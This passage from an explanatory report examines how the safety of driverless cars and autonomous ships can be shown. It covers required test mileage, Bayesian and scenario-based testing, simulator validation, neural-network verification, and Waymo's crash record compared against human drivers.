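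Open ocean suits this idea because traffic is light and there is usually no shoal nearby for a drifting ship to hit. But the conditions have to allow for a slow human response. If an officer takes ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand an alarm, two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each will close 9.3 km in that time. Large ships show up on radar and AIS well before that distance, but a 10 m boat without a radar reflector may not appear until it is 6.3 km away, the distance in the IMO's radar standard. A ship at 15 knots covers 6.3 km in less than 14 minutes, which would leave the officer under four minutes to avoid a stationary boat.

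The automation would therefore have to avoid small boats by itself, and the officer would be a backup mainly for problems that develop slowly. An empty bridge also has no human lookout, so the partners would have to determine whether sensors alone can satisfy the COLREG.

### How much a human backup is worth

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* explains why shipping relies on human supervision more than the car industry does. A ship is valuable enough to justify the cost of a staffed control centre, and it usually moves slowly enough for an operator to understand a problem and intervene. This argument is sound in open water but much weaker in a harbour, where there may be only seconds to act.

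People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking towards a phone, and Wróbel and colleagues say it is widely accepted that attention drifts when a task needs no regular action. Having a person respond to an alarm is a better safeguard than having them watch constantly, but only if the system detects its own failure, which the Cruise car did not.

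Suppose an automated system fails 100 times and raises an alarm in 70 cases. If people correct 90% of the failures with an alarm and 20% of those without, they will correct 69 in total. Of the 31 they miss, 24 had no alarm, so training operators to respond perfectly to every alarm would correct only seven more. Takeover tests that always begin with an alarm therefore make a human backup look more reliable than it is. Developers should also test failures without an alarm, after hours of uneventful monitoring and with several vehicles in trouble at once.

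## How much testing can show before deployment

The most direct way to test a driverless car is to drive it and count its crashes, which exposes faults in perception, planning and fallback together. But US roads have only about one death per 100 million miles driven, so a car has to travel very far before a record without deaths is strong evidence of safety.

### Distance without a death

Suppose a car causes λ deaths per mile on average, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, a developer needs a distance so long that a car with a rate of exactly λ would have a probability of only 1 − C of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C gives

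n = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below one per million miles, testing must cover about three million miles without a death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applied this to the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles (440 million km), which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

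The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Safer cars often fail too. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A test that allows one death needs 435 million miles.

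The test distance required also depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. The US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, when 173 million miles would have been enough. Kalra and Paddock's figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

### Showing that a car is better than human drivers

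Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer, because the developer has to tell two similar rates apart. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Chance alone often shifts a count of 43 by six or seven, so even after that distance, the car has only a 50% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Raising its chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. The general formula is

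n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's. The two numbers in the numerator set the 95% confidence and the 80% chance of success. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

Less serious events are more common and need less driving:

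| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

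In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls RAND's estimate that it would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years.

He is right that fleet size matters. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars, each driving about 34,000 to 52,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in 16 to 24 months, though 11 billion would take 50 to 80 years. But Waymo drives that far only because regulators already let it carry passengers, so a large fleet produces its evidence after deployment. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road.

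### Why a software change weakens the evidence

The formula assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test, which they rarely do. Developers update the software many times in the months or years that such a test would last. An update can introduce a fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did in how its cars behaved around school buses. Strictly speaking, the count of test miles has to restart with each release, because miles driven with the old software can't reveal faults in the new one.

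Lorenzo Strigini, the reliability researcher Jones was answering, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume nothing changes. He still finds the calculation useful, because a record too short to support a claim under that assumption is certainly too short without it.

Resetting the count after every repair can be too lenient. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing. Suppose a test car kills someone after 50 million miles and the developer fixes the fault. Under the formula above, restarting the count would require 275 million more miles. Keeping the death and the earlier miles in the count would require a total of 435 million, so 385 million would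 remain. If the death comes after more than 160 million miles, however, fewer than 275 million remain under this formula, so resetting is stricter. A cautious regulator could demand whichever remaining distance is longer.

### What prior knowledge can add

RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In practice, developers have other reasons to think a car is safe before they test it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such reasons with mileage using Bayes' theorem, which updates a prior probability in light of new evidence.

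Their method asks for only a few prior judgements, chiefly the probability θ that the car already meets a strict target of ε deaths per mile. It then makes the most pessimistic assumption compatible with them. If θ is 90%, it treats the other 10% as the chance that the car's rate is only just too high, which is the hardest case for a test drive to rule out. The distance without a death is then approximately

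n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (λ − ε).

If the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, the developer may still want 95% confidence only that it is at least as safe as they are. With a prior confidence θ of 90% that the car meets the target, it must drive 69 million miles without a death. With a θ of 50%, it must drive 273 million, almost the same as in RAND's calculation, and with 10%, 476 million. With a θ of 95%, it needs no test driving because the developer is already confident enough.

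The result therefore depends heavily on whether θ is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. This is reasonable for a brake controller but harder to defend for a whole driverless car, because there are few earlier systems to compare it with and because an emergency-stop system still relies on perception to detect when a stop is needed.

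Prior confidence also helps much less once someone has died. After one death, a developer with a θ of 90% needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. A standard calculation that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely gives a figure of only 1.15 billion, but Zhao and colleagues consider that calculation too optimistic.

The same approach gives partial credit for miles driven with older software. Suppose the old version covered 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the strong prior confidence was in the old version and applies to the new one only through the comparison between them. A very long clean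 record for the old version can even count against the new one, because it suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe and that any difference is therefore more likely to be for the worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. In its example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter data accumulates, so summer tests would still be needed.

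### The same calculation for ships

Statistics for ships usually count accidents per ship-year, meaning one ship in operation for one year. Eliopoulou, Alissafaki and Papanikolaou (2023), in *Statistical Analysis of Accidents and Review of Safety Level of Passenger Ships*, counted serious accidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021. For ferries that carry both passengers and vehicles, their rates lead to the following test lengths at 95% confidence:

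| Serious accident | Rate per ship-year | Ship-years needed without one | With 4 ships | With 40 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with another ship | 0.00401 | 747 | 187 years | 19 years |
| Grounding | 0.00451 | 664 | 166 years | 17 years |
| Contact with another object, such as a quay | 0.00835 | 359 | 90 years | 9 years |

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme has four ships in regular service. They would have to run without a collision until the 23rd century to show that their collision rate is as low as that of ordinary ferries. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 31,000 ship-years. All the ferries of this kind in the world accumulated 36,149 ship-years in the 22 years that Eliopoulou and colleagues studied.

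The benchmark is also less certain for ships than for cars. *Review of statistical data on ship accidents* (Bužančić Primorac and Parunov, 2016) gives annual collision probabilities for oil tankers from 0.00119 to 0.0103, which imply tests of roughly 2,500 and 290 ship-years respectively. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the lowest figure covers only accidents that let water into the hull. Counting minor events would shorten the test, but many of them have little to do with navigation software. The *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), from the European Union's maritime safety agency (EMSA), gives 131 casualties and incidents per 1,000 EU-flagged ships in 2024. A ship could beat that rate after 23 years without a casualty or incident, but the rate includes engine failures and people slipping on deck.

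A ship-year is also a crude measure of testing. More than half of the ferry collisions happened in or near port, so a year of harbour crossings tests collision avoidance far more than a year in the open ocean does.

### Testing scenarios instead of counting miles

Most driving is uneventful, so developers concentrate on the moments that could go wrong. They cut recordings into scenarios, such as a car pulling in ahead or a pedestrian stepping out, and describe each with a few numbers, such as speeds and distances. A database of these scenarios records how often each occurs. If scenario i occurs fᵢ times per mile and the car crashes in a proportion pᵢ of cases, the overall crash rate is

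λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

This makes the problem far smaller, because the developer can measure each pᵢ without driving the uneventful miles in between. But the sum covers only the scenarios in the database, so it omits rare cases that nobody has recorded, even dangerous ones.

Even within one scenario, crashes may be too rare to simulate directly. Suppose someone steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 10,000 passes, and the car hits them in 2% of those cases. That is two crashes per million passes, so an ordinary simulation needs 50 million passes to produce 100 crashes. Importance sampling makes the dangerous variants more common in the simulation, then corrects the result for this.

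Now suppose the developer makes someone step out in half of all simulated passes. In 10,000 passes, people step out 5,000 times and the car hits 100 of them. Because people step out 5,000 times as often as in real life, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is (100 / 5,000) / 10,000, or two per million again, with a typical random error of about 10%. This method needs 5,000 times fewer passes. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated road users to create dangerous encounters in this way and reported that tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

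The correction is accurate only if the figure of one in 10,000 is accurate. If people actually step out once in 2,000 passes, the estimate is five times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

A search for failures doesn't need these frequencies. An optimisation program can change a scenario step by step, reducing the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian until they collide. In 2022, Tobias Torben and colleagues applied a related method to collision avoidance on a small, fast vessel. They wrote requirements, including some from the COLREG, as formulas that scored each simulated encounter. The search used a statistical model to predict the scores of untested encounters, and favoured those with a low predicted score or high uncertainty when selecting the next one to simulate. It stopped when it found a violation or when the predictions for all the remaining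 encounters were certain enough. Such a search is very good at finding faults for engineers to fix, but it doesn't show how often those faults would occur in service. A search that finds no faults may have missed the scenarios that would reveal them.

Physical tests check what a simulation leaves out. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the vehicle's real computer to simulated sensor signals, which can expose an overload or a delay. On a test track, the whole car drives among dummies and other vehicles. Each run takes time, which limits how much track testing can show. A developer needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and the runs must be a fair sample of those cases. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 raises the number of runs to 2,995.

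Developers can also replay real crashes in simulation, with their software in place of one of the human drivers. Waymo did this in 2021 with 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When its software replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. The second result is stronger evidence, because the software had to react to somebody else's mistake, whereas in the first role it could prevent the situation just by not speeding or running red lights. But replaying human crashes can't test for failures that only a driverless car would cause, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

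### How far to trust a simulator

A simulator can give misleading results for three main reasons: its vehicle may move differently from the real one, its sensor data may be too clean, or its road users may behave unrealistically. Engineers check each part against measurements. They give the real and simulated cars the same brake command and compare the stopping distances. They check that the detector misses the same objects in simulated images as in real ones, because images can look realistic and still fail this test. They also compare the behavior of simulated road users with recorded traffic, for example in following distances and the frequency of near misses.

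They then repeat whole scenarios on a track and compare the outcomes with those in simulation. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this with a real car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They simulated encounters with a pedestrian, selected some that were safe in simulation and some that weren't, and staged them on the track with a dummy. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

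The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run, but not for replacing them. Its false alarms only wasted time. Missed hazards matter more, because about one in 15 of the scenarios it rated "safe" turned out to be unsafe, and a developer who relied on simulation alone would not have found them. Both percentages are rough because there were few track runs.

Simulation can also miss problems in other robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but tests on a physical rig exposed limits of the hardware.

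For ships, comparisons have concentrated on how the hull moves, and there are few figures for complete navigation systems. At the 2008 SIMMAN workshop, research groups predicted the manoeuvres of the same ship models without seeing the measured results, and their predictions varied widely. Even a moderate error matters. In simulation, the ship in the earlier steering example takes 88 seconds to turn 30° with 10° of rudder. If the real hull eventually turns at only 0.4 degrees per second instead of the simulated 0.5, it takes 104 seconds and, at 15 knots, travels about 120 m further. Standard manoeuvring trials take place in deep, calm water, so a simulator that matches them may still be wrong in a shallow channel or a gale.

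A simulator's validation holds only within certain limits, which developers need to write down. A June 2026 proposal for UN rules on automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

### What formal verification can prove

Even millions of simulations check only individual cases. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a defined set, including untested ones.

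Suppose a tiny network calculates a braking score from the gap x to the car ahead, in metres:

score = 2 × ReLU(30 − x) − ReLU(x − 22).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The car brakes if the score is positive. For any gap x between 20 and 24 m, the first term of the score lies between 12 and 20, and ReLU(x − 22), which is subtracted from it, lies between 0 and 2. The score is therefore at least 12 − 2 = 10, which proves that the car brakes at every gap in that range.

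In larger networks, such bounds become too loose because the calculation ignores how values are related. For example, if x lies between 20 and 24, the calculation places x − x between −4 and 4, although x − x is always zero. Verification programs therefore split the problem into cases, depending on whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes on its input. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The programs can rule out most of these in large groups, but the work can still grow very quickly as networks get larger.

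In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of this size, designed to replace the tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of the 45 networks had five inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. For 42 of them, the researchers proved that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Each proof covers infinitely many situations. Engineers could use the same method to check that a network choosing a ship's manoeuvres never selects a turn to port when another ship is close ahead.

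For networks that process images, the usual property is much narrower. The network's answer for one photograph must stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. Programs have proved this for many small and medium-sized classifiers. Since 2022, the field's annual competition has also included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, but some of the VGG16 tasks allow only a few pixels to change. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Researchers verified the networks that divide its sonar images into regions.

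Such a proof covers only tiny changes to the pixels of one image. If a pedestrian moves 10 cm to the side, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, so the proof doesn't cover the new image. The property also doesn't require the original answer to be right, so a network that misses a pedestrian in the photograph can satisfy it by missing them in every slightly altered version.

Nobody can specify "detects every pedestrian" for a verification program, because the specification would have to define exactly which images contain a pedestrian. A program that could decide this for any image would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. Researchers can instead define the images with a simulator, for example as every image it can draw with a person between 10 and 30 m ahead. The proof then covers only the people, clothes and weather that the simulator can draw, so the simulated images still have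 to be compared with real ones, as in any other simulated test.

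## What the operating record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. RAND calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have not passed that test, because they have been involved in fatal crashes. Their record is much better evidence about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are more common.

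### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required of all operators since 2021. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside or outside the car, was reportedly hurt, regardless of fault. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it requests the police report and checks how the police rated the worst injury. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers omit these too.

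The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. For this benchmark, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the second rate is the fair comparison. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

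Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. First, it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark becomes 5. Second, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes by 47%, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police.

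The table shows the results to June 2026. The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
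| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the result considerably. A standard Poisson calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the count, which corresponds to a reduction in serious crashes of 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. Both intervals treat the benchmark as exact, although it isn't. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%.

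A reduction of 74% is still large. But in September, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, based on an estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be about 510, so "at least" is too strong.

Waymo's cars improve least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, probably because other drivers often run into them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed crash reports from all US operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

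The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into 11 types, and the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The reduction for that type is still among the largest, although the mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

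Waymo's injury crashes do not appear to have become more frequent as its fleet expanded. It had about 122 in the 170.7 million miles driven by December 2025, or 0.71 per million miles, and about 61 in the 100.6 million miles since then, or 0.61 per million. The decrease could be due to chance. The number of serious crashes stayed at three, although Waymo does not include a case in this category until it has the police report.

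### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, also compared Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in June 2025. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore removed the operators' minor incidents instead of adjusting the human figures upwards.

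Three researchers reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those on private property, those with the automation switched off and those that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. A crash that set off an airbag counted as reportable, but one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene probably did not. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where this didn't happen.

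Researchers judged 22% of Waymo's crashes to be probably or possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 89 such crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, though with chance variation in the count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower and its single-vehicle crash rate 85% lower.

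The judgements were subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the whole difference. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to overlook 139, more than twice as many as they found.

The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found reductions of 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall rate, human drivers would have had two or three crashes over that distance.

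The two methods disagree most in San Francisco. IIHS found a smaller reduction there than in any other city except Austin, but Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes, the largest of any city. This is partly because the studies count different crashes. Waymo (2025) says that California's police data systematically omit many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look safer than they are in the IIHS comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suspects inconsistent police reporting. The benchmarks differ too, because IIHS used the whole urban area without giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

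Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage difference between the two in a given city therefore depends more on the benchmark than on how the Waymo cars drove there.

### Deaths

Operators reported no fatal crashes in the period IIHS studied. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo car and died after another vehicle struck him. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo car drove dangerously, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so a comparison of deaths on the same basis would have to include both.

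If these were the only two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the rate was 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.7. The US average of roughly one death per 100 million miles is well inside that range, but it is an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough to settle the question, and it does not publish a separate comparison of deaths.

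The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely. Waymo's cars have no driver to drink or text, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit. But deaths may not fall by as much, because a rare software failure could be unusually lethal, or another driver could cause a fatal crash that the Waymo car cannot avoid. On 16 November 2026 in Phoenix, a car travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo car, sending three people to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, 2026). One more serious crash in the June figures would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 93%.

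### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Comparing Waymo's crashes with human crashes in the same counties largely answers this objection for city streets, but the result does not extend to other roads. Waymo has too few freeway miles to publish a comparison, and its data include little or no driving in snow. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

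A second objection is that average human drivers are a low standard, since they include people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change present road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models. Old cars therefore don't explain the gap, but the comparison still includes drunk drivers.

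Professional drivers might be a better comparison for driverless taxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but its data included only about a million driverless pilot miles from Waymo. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash types.

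Company authorship is a reasonable concern, although Waymo publishes its data for others to check. The IIHS study is only partly independent, because it uses Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to explain the whole difference that IIHS found. Biased descriptions are harder to rule out. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The IIHS researchers read similar descriptions, but they were mainly judging how severe a crash was, which depends less on who hit whom.

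Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the driverless crashes he compared with human ones, somebody was injured in 28% overall and in 44% of those with a passenger. Somebody was injured in 66% of the human crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the 28% and 66% injury rates.

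Waymo points out that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag argument is strong, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. As a rough check, multiplying Waymo's 183 injury crashes by Jang's ratio of 44 to 28 gives about 285, still 72% below the benchmark.

The crash rate measures how safely the software drives with help from remote agents, including the agent in Austin who gave the wrong answer about a school bus. That help doesn't bias the rate. Waymo cites an independent audit of its remote assistance, but the old crash rate might no longer apply if the company had each agent support many more cars.

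Crash rates also omit other harms. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not the delay its cars caused to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. They also leave out illegally passing a school bus unless there is a crash. Regulators therefore need separate counts of such events, preferably divided by the number of opportunities for them to occur.

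### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Teoh and colleagues report that the child was nine and had minor injuries.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. It estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That comparison uses a different standard from the one Waymo applies to its fleet. The attentive driver in its model is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, which is better than average human driving.

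The difference between 6 and 14 mph depends on a fraction of a second. Braking hard at 7 m/s², a car needs 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph but only 1.3 m to slow to 14 mph. The human driver in Waymo's comparison would have started braking about 2.3 m later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. An independent check would need the car's video, to establish when the child first became visible, and a well-supported estimate of how quickly people react when a child appears.

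The comparison also depends on how fast the human driver is assumed to have been going when the child appeared. At 10 mph, the same braking would have stopped the human driver's car before it reached the child, even with the extra 0.3 seconds. An attentive driver might well have slowed down that much beside double-parked cars outside a school. A comparison that starts both cars at the same speed can test the Waymo car's reaction, but not whether it was going too fast.

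NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for its surroundings, and the NTSB opened another. In July, Teoh and colleagues cited the opening of the NTSB investigation but no findings. Waymo's estimate is plausible as a claim about braking, but it does not establish whether the car was cautious enough, and a single collision cannot show how often the cars approach such places too fast.

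### Why other operators can't be ranked

US operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. It found ten reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. Zoox's crash rate would equal the human rate if its cars had driven 2.5 million miles, and Waymo's rate if they had driven 7.8 million.

Tesla publishes distances between collisions for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but these measure the software and a human driver together. Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions of its 2025 robotaxi crashes in Austin from public files as confidential, so outsiders could not apply the IIHS test. Waymo's descriptions are more informative. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces one report, in which a pickup truck going the wrong way down a one-way street in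 Atlanta turned and its trailer scraped a stationary Waymo car. The exact date and street names are blacked out, but the sequence of events is clear.

Apollo Go has driven a comparable total distance, more than 390 million km (about 240 million miles). But NHTSA's order doesn't cover driving in China, so its public files contain no matching list of crashes, and distance alone isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. Any rate the company published would need a precise definition. For example, a hypothetical rate of one airbag deployment per 10 million km (0.16 per million miles) would be lower than Waymo's 0.29 if it counted airbags in any vehicle involved, but three times Waymo's 0.05 if it counted only those in the operator's own cars.

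Even NHTSA's files can be misinterpreted. Waymo entered "none" as the driver type for driverless trips, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company, so this filter excluded almost all of Cruise's driverless crashes. Towing is also an unreliable measure of a crash's severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because operators collect a car that can't resume driving even if the damage is slight.

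Since the June 2025 rule change, an operator generally has to report a collision with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage if its car hit something, but not if another vehicle hit its car. A fall in an operator's total after that date may therefore be due to the new rules. Waymo stopped comparing its minor-damage crashes with those of human drivers for this reason, but it expects no effect on its injury and airbag figures.

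### Ships

No comparable accident rate can be calculated for autonomous ships. The public record consists mainly of isolated incidents, many involving small experimental or naval craft.

Reuters reported two incidents in US Navy trials in 2025. In one, off California, an unmanned boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In the other, an unmanned boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. These were tests of fast military craft, so they are weak evidence of how often a cargo ship would collide, but they show that faults can arise between two suppliers' systems even if each works alone.

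A mechanical failure ended the research vessel *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*'s first attempt to cross the Atlantic, in 2021. On its second attempt, in 2022, faults in its power system forced it to divert to the Azores and then to Nova Scotia. A crew might have repaired some of these faults at sea, so an accident rate for unmanned ships has to include breakdowns as well as navigational errors.

The commercial ships in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme offer better conditions for collecting data, but they have not been operating long. The four ships passed inspection between December 2025 and March 2026, so they could have accumulated only a little over three ship-years by early December 2026. At the collision rate of ordinary ferries, the chance of a collision in that time would be about 1.4%, so a clean record would be expected even with mediocre software.

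Avikus has received more than 500 orders for its system, but that figure doesn't measure how long the system has controlled ships, or where. A useful incident rate would require the hours under automatic control, separated into open sea, coastal waters and harbours, and a record of every collision, grounding and loss of control. It would also require the same figures for similar ships with ordinary crews, for comparison.

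## Safety cases for learned components

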